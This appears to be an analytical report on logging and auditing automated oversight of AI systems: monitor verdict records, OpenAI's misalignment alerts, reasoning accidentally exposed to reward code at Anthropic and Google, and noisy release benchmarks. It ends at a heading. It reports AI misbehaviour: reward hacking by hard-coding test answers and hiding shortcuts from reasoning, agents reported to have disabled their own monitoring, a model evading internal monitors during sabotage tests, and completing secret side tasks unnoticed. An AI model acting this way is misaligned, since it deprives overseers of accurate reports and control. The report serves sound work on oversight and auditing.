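# Self-describing records of automated oversight decisions about AI systems

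## What an oversight decision record contains

An oversight decision constrains or checks an AI system, such as whether to approve a new model for sale, stop a conversation, or take a faulty version out of service. Software now makes many of these decisions with no person involved and usually logs each one, but log designs differ widely in how much an entry records. People tend to need the entry months later, when the settings have changed and whoever chose them may have left.

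Oversight decisions come in three kinds. One is a gate, which lets a model, a version or an action proceed only if it meets set conditions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a gate in the company's programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each command before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or hard to undo.

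A monitor is software, often an AI model, that reviews a system's behaviour and flags or stops it. Its ruling on one piece of behaviour is a monitoring verdict. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a service that gives such verdicts. A developer sends the service a text or an image and gets back a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harmful content.

A rollback returns a deployed system to an earlier version. Suppose a bank updates its chatbot at noon, the share of failed replies rises from 1 to 6 per cent, and the deployment software restores the previous version at 12:10.

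People often read an oversight decision record to settle a complaint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later call unsuitable. The compliance staff need to know which model version was answering customers that day, which prompts and settings it used, and who had approved it. According to the paper, in many deployments those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

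An engineer opens the same record after a failure to find the setting that caused it. An auditor uses records to test a claim about thousands of decisions at once. Regulators and affected users also have a legal basis for using the record. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the EU's data protection law gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Affected users are in the weakest position because they can't access the company's systems and have only whatever record the company gives them.

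### One verdict, written three ways

In an invented case, a monitor scores a customer's conversation with a chatbot 0.78 for risk of harm at 14:07 on 3 March 2025. It lets the conversation continue because the score is below 0.80, the threshold for stopping it. Two days earlier the threshold was 0.75, so the same score would have stopped the conversation. In March 2026 the customer complains that the company should have stepped in.

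A minimal record holds the outcome, the time and identifiers, and little else:

```
decision       d-48213
time           2025-03-03 14:07:22 UTC
subject        conversation c-9051
monitor        chat-monitor
score          0.78
outcome        continue
```

Someone reading this record a year later can see that the score was fairly high, at 0.78, and that the conversation continued. They can't tell whether the score was below the threshold or whether it was above and a fault kept the monitor from acting.

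Real services return similar results. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The result doesn't include the threshold for either category, and its model field holds an alias ending in "latest". OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that developers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate their policies. A developer who files only the result therefore has a score whose scale may have changed since it was recorded. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) also includes the model version and the threshold in each entry, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the rule as well as the score.

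A referenced record names its configuration and data by digest and relies on an archive to hold them. The configuration here means all the settings in force at the time, including versions, prompts, rules and the routing of alerts. A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, it has 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always gives the same digest, while changing 0.80 to 0.75 gives an entirely different one. Nobody can work back from the digest to the file, short of guessing the contents and checking the guess. The referenced record keeps the six lines above and adds:

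```
model          chat-monitor 4.2, sha256:71d0...
configuration  sha256:c83a...
conversation   sha256:05be...
tuning data    sha256:e94f...
archive        config-store/2025
```

An embedded record contains its configuration, thresholds and data provenance in full. (Data provenance means where the data behind a decision came from, in which version, and what somebody did to it.) This is "self-describing" in the strict sense. In place of the pointers, the reader finds the settings themselves:

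```
model          chat-monitor 4.2, sha256:71d0...
threshold      0.80; stop at or above
               in force since 2025-03-02 09:30 UTC
prompt         [full text, 640 words]
rules          [full text, 12 rules]
alerts         0.90 or above: page the duty reviewer
conversation   c-9051, sha256:05be...
tuning data    2,000 labelled chats, set 7, January 2025;
               names and duplicates removed
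```

Even a self-describing record contains only a digest of the model. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can take up many gigabytes, so copying them into every log entry would be impractical. The conversation is also stored as a digest, although a company could choose to include the text.

The table shows what a reader can find out in March 2026. For the comparisons with 1 March, the reader also needs a record of any decision made that day.

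| Question | Minimal | Referenced, archive intact | Referenced, archive lost | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the outcome, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What was the threshold? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does a score of 0.78 lead to "continue" under it? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had the configuration changed since 1 March? | No | Yes, in detail | Yes, but not how | Yes, in detail |
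| Would the threshold of 1 March have stopped the conversation? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would the monitor give 0.78 again? | No | Only with the model and the conversation | No | Only with the model and the conversation |

The referenced record is still of some use after the archive is lost. Its configuration digest differs from the one of 1 March, so the configuration changed, but the change might have been to the threshold or only to the address for alerts. If an engineer finds an old configuration file on a laptop, the digest can be used to check whether it is the right one. If the right file is never found, the complaint can't be answered.

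Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar constructed case. An agent sends an email that needed a person's prior approval, but a storage migration has destroyed the hour of the approval log that would show whether anyone gave it. The verdict is "undecidable", because the missing records don't establish that approval was missing. The lost log is a separate finding against the company. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the more general point that omitting one required field from the record format makes a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. In this report's invented case, that field is a single number, and copying "0.80" into the referenced record would make three rows of the table checkable even with the archive gone.

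### Signatures, hash chains and replay

The signer's software computes a digital signature from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the secret key signed this exact text. If a character changes afterwards, verification fails. A valid signature does not show that the record is true. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system for sealing records of agent runs, and concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and that no later check will catch it.

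A hash chain protects a whole log. In the version *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row holds a sequence number, the previous row's digest, and its own digest, which software computes from those two values and the row's contents. To check the log, a program recomputes the digests from the first row onwards and reports the first mismatch. If somebody later changed 0.80 to 0.85 in the row for 3 March, that row's digest would no longer match its contents. Somebody who controls the entire log could recompute that digest and every later one, so a careful operator regularly saves the newest digest in an outside store that nobody can rewrite.

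Replay means running a past decision again from its record to check whether the result is the same. For the 0.78 verdict, this could mean two different operations. One is to apply the rule again. Because 0.78 is below 0.80, the conversation continues, and the answer will be the same every time. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, relies on this kind of replay. It treats each authorisation as a fixed function of the action, the policy and the state of the system, and records all three, so an auditor can test an old action against a new policy without running the agent again. Under the threshold of 1 March, for example, the result for 0.78 is "stop".

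The other operation is to run the monitor on the conversation again. AI models can give different outputs for the same input, so the new score might be 0.76 or 0.81. NovaFabric avoids this by storing the model's responses in a signed "capsule" and playing them back. Seyedkazemi Ardebili observed no call to a live model in any of ten test scenarios. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not substitute stored responses for the tools' replies. Even a record meant to be complete can lack something that replay needs. Playing back a stored score of 0.78 also tests only what the software did with it, not whether the monitor would produce it again.

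### What a record can establish

Three claims about the verdict of 3 March are easy to confuse: that nobody has altered the record, that the decision followed from the configuration, and that the decision was right.

Signatures and hash chains can reveal only changes made after the software has written the record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain, then made it omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28. They studied agent logs, but the same limit applies to a monitor's records. If a bug made a monitor apply a threshold of 0.85 but record 0.80, the chain would still verify. Zhao points out that a signature also cannot reveal an entry that the software never wrote.

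A second log outside the harness did work. By comparing the two logs, Dai and colleagues detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. This complicates the choice between designs, because a configuration archive that another team keeps provides a second account, which a monitor's embedded record about itself cannot provide, however detailed it is.

The reader needs the threshold to check whether the decision followed from the configuration, which takes only a second because it just means applying the rule again.

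The configuration cannot establish whether letting the conversation continue was right, because that depends on what happened during the conversation and afterwards. Chandrasekaran states that auditability, meaning that someone can trace and replay a decision, is "not a guarantee of correctness". In its own tests, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each and ran the same commands through its classifier, which blocked 937. Flawless records of the other 116 would show unaltered entries and verdicts that followed from the settings, but all 116 verdicts would be wrong. The researchers knew this only because they had planted the commands.

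In the invented case, the mistake, if there was one, may have been raising the threshold on 2 March. The embedded record gives the date of that change but no reason for it. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and their rationale in the same log as the technical events, so that the reader would at least know who to ask.

### The arguments over embedding

Embedded records are useful partly because the parts of an oversight system can change separately. A model, its prompt, its rules and its threshold each have their own versions and often their own owners. Seyedkazemi Ardebili argues that evidence about an agent has to capture all such parts together, at the time of the run, in a form that outlives the vendor and the model version. A record that only points to these parts depends on a working archive, and on someone with permission to open it, for as long as questions may arrive. Companies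 close or migrate their storage, and staff delete settings they think are old. The customer who complains in 2026 and an outside auditor never had access to the archive. With an embedded record, either can compare 0.78 with 0.80 without asking the company for anything more.

Self-describing records cost more to keep because each entry repeats pages of settings that rarely change, and the cost grows with the number of decisions. A worse problem is that they can leak secrets or personal data. Anyone who receives a copy of an embedded record also receives the monitor's prompt and rules, and a person who learns that the threshold is 0.80 knows how much the monitor will tolerate. If the company adds the conversation, the record also exposes the customer's private information unless somebody hides or erases it. It is also unclear whether anyone will read it all. Ojewale and colleagues expect monitoring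 to generate millions of records, which only software could sift. Detail does not make readers vigilant either. When Dai and colleagues altered full agent logs, a panel of human readers noticed 37 per cent of the altered copies, and an AI reader that rarely raised false alarms noticed 49 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts they see. That figure is only indirect evidence, because a prompt in the middle of a task is not an archived record, but it suggests that checking can quickly turn into habitual approval.

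The word "leakage" confuses this debate because it has two unrelated meanings. Engineers use it for disclosure, such as when a customer's conversation appears in a log that a contractor can open. Machine-learning papers use "data leakage" for data contamination, in which test data reaches a model in training and inflates its scores. A fuller record makes disclosure more likely, but it can help reveal contamination. If a release gate's record names the test set, its version and the model's training data, a later reader can look for overlap between them. However, a record that quotes the test questions will cause contamination if a copy ends up in the next model's training data.

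## OpenAI's monitoring alerts: a record with few fields

OpenAI runs a monitor over the agents that other companies build on its models, and the alerts those companies receive are close to minimal records. The monitor looks for misalignment, here meaning that an agent does something other than what its user wanted. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, it reviews an agent's actions and its reasoning (the text a model writes while working out what to do). It focuses on consequential steps, such as sending or reading sensitive data and making destructive changes.

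OpenAI introduced the monitor with its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concluded Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wanted a second layer of defence in case the model took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

Claude Code's classifier checks a command before it runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor works asynchronously while the agent continues to act. The agent may therefore have deleted files by the time the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't restore them. The customer then needs the record to work out what the agent has done and what needs repair.

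### Which requests the monitor covers

A developer's program reaches OpenAI's models through an interface, and coverage depends on which interface it uses and how it carries a conversation from one request to the next. OpenAI gives these rules for the models that the system covers:

| Request | Does the monitor review it? | Can it stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes |
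| Responses API, with none of the three | Yes | No, though it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The monitor can detect and block a new request that continues a conversation it has flagged if the program uses persisted reasoning (which keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to later requests), a WebSocket (a connection that stays open) or compaction (which condenses a long conversation). When a request is blocked, the program receives an error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`, and there is no general way to resume.

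People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get more information. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells them to open the findings, read the full explanation and compare it with what they wanted. In some cases, they can then let the agent continue.

OpenAI's accounts of the monitor's coverage don't agree. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitor covers all use of Astra with tools by outside customers. OpenAI's help page lists only Responses API requests that use one of the three mechanisms, while the developer guide also includes those that use none. The differences may come from loose wording, or from OpenAI writing the pages at different times. But a company asking in 2028 whether the monitor was reviewing its agent on a certain day in September 2026 could get a different answer from each page. If it received no alert that day, it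 would have no record showing which answer is correct.

### The nine fields

A customer who wants alerts first sets up a webhook, an address to which OpenAI's server sends a message when something happens. The message has its own identifier, type and time, but all it holds about the finding is an alert identifier. The customer's software uses that identifier to fetch the alert itself. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists its fields and gives an example:

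| Field | Value in the example | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | alert_0123... | Which alert this is |
| `object` | safety.alert | That it is an alert; the value never changes |
| `created_at` | 25 August 2026, 12:00 UTC (converted from seconds) | When OpenAI created the alert, which may be later than the action |
| `model` | gpt-6-astra | Presumably the model behind the agent, not the monitor |
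| `request_id` | req_123 | Which request to look up |
| `response_id` | resp_123 | Which response to look up |
| `error_type` | potentially_unintended_data_access | The category of concern |
| `reason` | Potentially unintended data access. | The category again, in plain words |
| `request_paused` | true | That OpenAI registered a block |

There are four categories: data transfer, data access, destructive activity and "other". OpenAI derives the `reason` field from the category, and in the example it is the same phrase without the underscores, so the record describes the finding only with one of four labels. The value of `request_paused` means that OpenAI registered a block. OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, so the customer has to check its own task records.

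Even the error code could mislead somebody who finds it in an old log, because "policy violation" reads like a verdict against the customer or the agent. The guide explains that a flag only means somebody should review the agent's actions. It doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. This explanation is on OpenAI's website but not in the alert.

The `reason` field is empty in alerts about requests made under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI doesn't keep the content of a customer's requests. OpenAI says it can't give a detailed explanation of what it detected in these cases, which makes sense if the explanation would draw on a conversation it hasn't kept. But software could still produce the stock phrase from the category alone, so OpenAI may withhold all explanatory text from these alerts. The customer loses little as long as the alert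 still includes the category. It matters more that nobody at OpenAI can go back to the conversation if the customer disputes the flag.

OpenAI states that alert delivery and retrieval "do not provide a complete audit history". A failed retrieval returns the same error code whether the alert is missing, incomplete or inaccessible to the customer. A customer who saves only the webhook messages has a list of pointers to alerts in OpenAI's archive. Unlike a referenced record, these messages include no digest to show whether an alert has since changed. OpenAI signs the messages, but the customer checks the signature with a secret that both sides hold. The signature assures the customer that a message came from OpenAI, but an outsider has less reason to trust it because the customer could have produced the same signature. It is safer to fetch each alert as soon as the message arrives and save it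 with the agent's own logs.

### Disputing a flag

The documented alert doesn't include the monitor's version, a score, a threshold or the instructions OpenAI gave the monitor. How much these omissions matter depends on what the customer is trying to show.

Suppose an accounting firm's agent is moving ten years of client invoices to a new storage provider. The monitor stops the agent halfway under the category "data transfer", and the firm misses a filing deadline. The firm had asked for the transfer and wants OpenAI to accept that the flag was wrong.

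Much of the evidence for the firm's case is in its own files. The firm can use the response identifier to find the agent's tool calls, which show what the agent sent and where, and compare them with its instructions. If the invoices went to the address the firm had given, the transfer was authorised, whatever the monitor's threshold was. This only works if the firm kept those files, which is why OpenAI tells customers to preserve identifiers, tool calls and application records after a stop. But one response can involve many tool calls, and the alert doesn't specify which of them was flagged. It may have been triggered by a password file that the agent copied along with the invoices, in which case the firm would be defending the wrong action.

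Of the four omissions, the monitor's instructions matter most here, because the dispute is over the word "unintended". Those instructions might count the firm's standing instructions as permission, or only the user's latest message. If the firm doesn't know which, it can argue that its agent behaved properly, but not that the monitor misapplied its own rules.

The monitor's version matters if the firm runs the job again. OpenAI expects the monitor to stop some legitimate work and plans to keep calibrating it. If the same transfer goes through in November, the firm can't tell whether its agent behaved differently or OpenAI changed the monitor. A version label would at least show whether the monitor had changed, even if nobody outside OpenAI knew what the version contained.

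The score and threshold would help least. A score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80 shows that the decision was close, which is useful to a customer with hundreds of flags but doesn't show that any one of them was mistaken. In the invented complaint about the chatbot, the threshold mattered because somebody had just raised it. OpenAI describes the monitor as a system of classifiers, so it may not have a single threshold, and a full record might need a version and threshold for each classifier.

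### Why a provider might leave so much out

OpenAI doesn't give its reasons. It calls the text in the `reason` field "customer-safe", which suggests that it holds some detail back on purpose, but it doesn't define the term. The reasons suggested below are inferences.

OpenAI may want to hide the monitor's instructions and thresholds from anyone trying to evade it, including the agent itself. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Privacy is another likely reason the record has few fields. A company that recalibrates often may also not want customers to write software that depends on a particular score.

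Saving storage can't be much of a reason to leave the instructions out. The alert in the example is a few hundred characters long, and OpenAI creates one only when the monitor flags something, so adding several pages of instructions would use few resources compared with the monitoring itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's similar internal system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models under review.

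The risk of evasion is a fair reason to withhold instructions and thresholds. It is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence, because OpenAI already explains its findings to ChatGPT and Codex users, who could misuse them just as easily. It is hardly a reason to withhold a version label, which would reveal only that something had changed.

### OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its staff use. In March 2026 it reported that this monitor, then running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

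That figure is a share of coding traffic only. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other model use that involved tools. It has since widened the coverage and set a stricter procedure. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

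To check whether staff had followed this procedure, an auditor would need to know when the concern surfaced, when the alert went out, who received it, what they concluded and when they paused the run. OpenAI may well keep all of this, but its accounts of the monitoring describe only what the system reads and whom it alerts, not what it records for each verdict or how long the company keeps those records. OpenAI does publish reports on selected cases, and released the first six in September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. These reports can't show how often the monitor is wrong, because that would take a sample of ordinary verdicts, including the many cases in which the monitor presumably found nothing.

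### Decisions that leave no record

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

A log of findings can be complete and accurate even if the alert routing never delivers them to a person. OpenAI's nine fields include nothing about delivery, so an alert that a duty engineer read within a minute looks the same as one sent to an abandoned address. A record meant to show that oversight worked therefore has to include where the alert went and who acknowledged it.

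A monitor that isn't running is harder to notice because it writes nothing. Suppose a customer's agent deletes a database and no alert arrives. The monitor may have reviewed the deletion and judged that the user wanted it. Or the agent may have been using the Chat Completions API, the webhook may have failed, or the monitor may have been down. The customer's log is empty in each case. Embedding the configuration in every alert wouldn't help, because the customer receives no alert.

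People can detect when a monitor isn't running if it also records its activity, for example with an hourly count of the requests it has reviewed. They have to compare that count with one from a separate system, much as Dai and colleagues caught altered agent logs by comparing them with a second log. If the agent sent 5,000 requests between two and three o'clock and the monitor reviewed 3,200, then 1,800 went unchecked. OpenAI's customers can count the requests they send, but the alerts don't include the number the monitor reviewed.

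## Reasoning exposed to the reward signal at Anthropic and Google

A monitor can review every request and still miss misbehaviour if the agent has stopped writing about it in its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is useful because it may contain things that training has discouraged in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Whether it does depends partly on how the company trained the model. Anthropic and Google have both accidentally let reasoning affect training scores.

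In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and software called reward code scores each attempt, or episode. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a program until it passes its tests. A model that can't find the bug may write in its reasoning that it will hard-code the answers the tests expect, and then do so. Engineers call such shortcuts reward hacking. If the reward code also receives the reasoning and penalizes that sentence, the model can score higher by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving out the sentence may raise the score more, because the model still gets the reward for passing the tests.

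Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the score. If they fail, a monitor may later find nothing suspicious in the reasoning of a model that still takes shortcuts. However, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier studies gave inconsistent results on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less useful to monitors.

### The penalty in Google's training run

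Google has measured the effect in one case. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

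If the 26 per cent rise roughly reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 89 to 80, while the number left out would rise from 11 to 46. Somebody who relied on the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly, and somebody who counted suspicious words would think it had more than halved.

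In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to the reward signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the affected run. But that run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model that Google sells.

### Anthropic's errors

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that the company had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

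Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model disclosed that an error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't list Opus 4.5 among the affected models, so the December statement may well have been true of that model, though it would have been false of Opus 4.6.

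Anthropic's account doesn't date the start of the error or its discovery. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 appeared in February and the disclosure on 7 April, so the error had entered training at least two months before it was made public. It affected three models and later a fourth. A comment under Redwood's post on the errors puts the share of affected episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 at 7.8 per cent.

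That post is Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Redwood, an AI safety research group, points out that Anthropic had already had a warning from a separate error, which Anthropic described in Opus 4.6's system card. That error had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples in the model's training, mostly near the end. Redwood argues that the company should have reworked its process then. Instead, a far larger exposure in the same model went unnoticed.

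Redwood also lists an older case, involving Claude Opus 4, that seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid training on the reasoning.

Nobody has shown how much harm the 8 per cent did. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected Mythos Preview's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of runs with long reasoning. Earlier models almost never succeeded, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general. According to another comment on the post, Anthropic greatly reduced the exposure for Claude Opus 4.8 and saw no significant change in SHADE-Arena results compared with Opus 4.7. Redwood guesses that the accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's.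 It suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from answers very strictly, so training on the answers shapes the reasoning too.

One reader objected that no harm was possible, because the reward code in office or computer tasks only needs to check whether the job is done and would ignore the reasoning even if it received it. Another replied that the scoring might well have involved a model with general instructions about good behaviour, which would mark down a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's report partly supports the reply. In some cases the reasoning had gone to preference models, which score an output by predicting how much people would like it. Anthropic concludes that this "would have applied some supervision" to the reasoning.

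### Redwood's two checks

Redwood proposes that somebody read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received. If a share *p* of episodes is faulty, the chance that *n* random samples include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault in 8 per cent of episodes, that is 0.92^100, or about 0.00024, so the check would miss the fault about once in 4,000 tries. It would catch a fault in 0.01 per cent of episodes only about once in 100 tries.

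| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 99.98 per cent | 36 |
| 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent | About 30,000 |

This assumes that the reader recognises the fault on sight. Redwood adds that the reader would need to know that reasoning wasn't supposed to be there, which isn't obvious to someone whose job is to look for wrong scores.

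Where the samples come from matters when a fault is rare. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the reading on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Suppose a fault affects 0.01 per cent of all episodes, all in the last hundredth of the run. It then affects 1 per cent of the episodes in that stretch, so 100 samples from there would catch it 63 per cent of the time.

In Redwood's other check, an engineer takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and runs the reward function again. If the score changes, the reward function must have received the reasoning. Some reward functions give slightly different scores on identical input, so the engineer first has to measure that variation and then look for larger differences. Software can run this check on many thousands of episodes, which makes it better suited to finding rare faults.

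The two checks can give different results. If the reward code receives the reasoning but doesn't use it, someone reading the input will find the fault, but altering the reasoning won't change the score. This is the situation the objecting reader had in mind, and running both checks on the affected episodes would show how often it occurred. The alteration also has to be one that could plausibly affect a score. Swapping a few neutral words might not change the score, but adding "I will fake the test results" probably would if a preference model were scoring the reasoning.

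Redwood estimates, as an outsider, that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable check on new training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Even ten times that effort would be small for a company that trains models of this size. Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams at Anthropic built training tasks in parallel, each could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A commenter said that software teams solved this kind of problem long ago with automated tests that run before each serious deployment.

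### How the companies responded

Anthropic acknowledged finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It doesn't believe they pose significant safety risks at this model's capability level, but says they reflect a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It also says that a model's reasoning isn't a reliable guide to whether it is attempting harm, and Redwood accepts that Anthropic's safety case doesn't rely much on reasoning. Reasoning was less exposed to the reward signal in Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic changed something.

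An outsider can't tell from the risk report how Anthropic found the error. According to a footnote, the company removed some text from the paragraph describing the error to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic makes the removed text available to its staff and some external reviewers, and asks the reviewers to comment on whether the cuts are appropriate.

Google had hidden the reasoning before the comparison run. Dragan and Popa present the affected run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

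### Declared settings and actual inputs

A training score isn't itself an oversight decision, but a mistake in it can weaken every later verdict that depends on the model's reasoning. An ordinary configuration record might not reveal the mistake. Here is an invented one for a single episode:

```
episode        e-770312
environment    spreadsheet-tasks, version 12
reasoning      exclude from reward input
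reward code    sha256:9ab4...
score          0.64
```

Suppose a bug in the program that assembles the input makes it ignore the "exclude" setting. The reward code then receives this:

```
task           [full text, 310 words]
reasoning      [full text, 1,900 words]
answer         [full text, 120 words]
```

Every line of the first record is accurate. The engineers did choose "exclude", and the digest matches the reward code, which is not itself faulty. A signature would verify, and embedding the whole configuration would add more pages of correct settings. Replay might not help either, because rerunning the same faulty program would give 0.64 again.

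The declared setting is still worth recording, as are the settings of a release test, which can change its score. For Opus 4, a required field for this setting might have made someone at Anthropic decide on a policy. But only a record of the actual input, captured where it enters the reward code, would show that the bug had overridden the setting.

The input in this example is 2,330 words, or about 14 kilobytes, so storing inputs of that size for ten million episodes would take about 140 gigabytes. A company training such models can afford that, though episodes with screenshots would need far more. Recording only a digest of each input takes less space, about 640 megabytes for ten million episodes. A separate program can then assemble each input as it should have been, without the reasoning, and compare the digests. Any mismatch means that the reward code received something else. The separate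 program must not share code with the one under test, or it could repeat the bug and produce a matching digest.

Full inputs would also be sensitive because they contain the training tasks and perhaps the scoring instructions, which competitors would like to have and which must stay out of later training data. An outside auditor could check the digest comparison without receiving all the full inputs, but would need some of them to see what had gone wrong.

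Somebody also has to examine the records. Anthropic worked out the share of affected episodes and named the three areas, so it must have kept enough information to trace the error once it knew what to search for. Google likewise got its figures by analysing an existing run. Anthropic could probably have found the error months earlier from material it already had.

The company was already evaluating its tasks before training for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, and it fixed numerous problems. It also monitored the model's behaviour during training. In a test, a key part of that monitoring detected about 90 per cent of known reward hacks often enough for them to count as severe issues. But the reward code can receive the wrong text in an episode where the model behaves perfectly well, which leaves a behaviour monitor with nothing to flag.

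The company could use software to search all the inputs instead of 100. It already has each episode's reasoning, so a program can check whether passages from it appear in what the reward code received. This would catch even the 0.01 per cent fault, provided that the reasoning arrived word for word. It would miss a summary of the reasoning. It also wouldn't help with Redwood's other concern, that a model does some of its thinking in the answer, which the reward code is supposed to read.

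A complete set of inputs for one model would still leave out part of the history. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that earlier Claude models had produced, and some of these transcripts had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. Those models had learned from still earlier ones in the same way, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. To find out whether Mythos Preview inherited a habit of doing so, an investigator would need the provenance of each set of transcripts, including which model wrote them and what that model's reward code had received.

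## Release tests whose results change when rerun

A release gate often relies on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading the answers. Software calculates the share of answers graded right, and the release goes ahead if that share reaches the pass mark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that measuring a model's abilities accurately matters for deployment and safety decisions. But a second run of the same test can reverse the result, and the record may lack the setting that would explain why.

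### A pass mark of 80 per cent

Suppose a release test has 500 questions, and a model must get 80 per cent, or 400, right to pass. The model's true rate, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar questions, is 81 per cent, so on average it will get 405 right. If each answer is independent, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical result falls from the average) is √(500 × 0.81 × 0.19), or about 8.8 questions. The pass mark is only five questions below the average, so this model will often fail by chance alone.

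| True rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent | 31 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 53 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 81 per cent | 74 per cent | 98 per cent |

The 81 per cent model would need a test of roughly 4,200 questions to pass 95 per cent of the time. The last column shows why a record should include the number of attempts. A company that runs the test three times and files only the best result will usually approve a model that falls short of the company's standard.

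These figures assume new questions each time. Results vary less when the same 500 questions are reused, because the model always gets some of them right. If it always answers 350 correctly, always misses 50, and gets each of the other 100 right 55 per cent of the time, it passes 87 per cent of reruns. About one rerun in eight still blocks the release, even though the model, questions and threshold are the same.

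### The same model on different hardware

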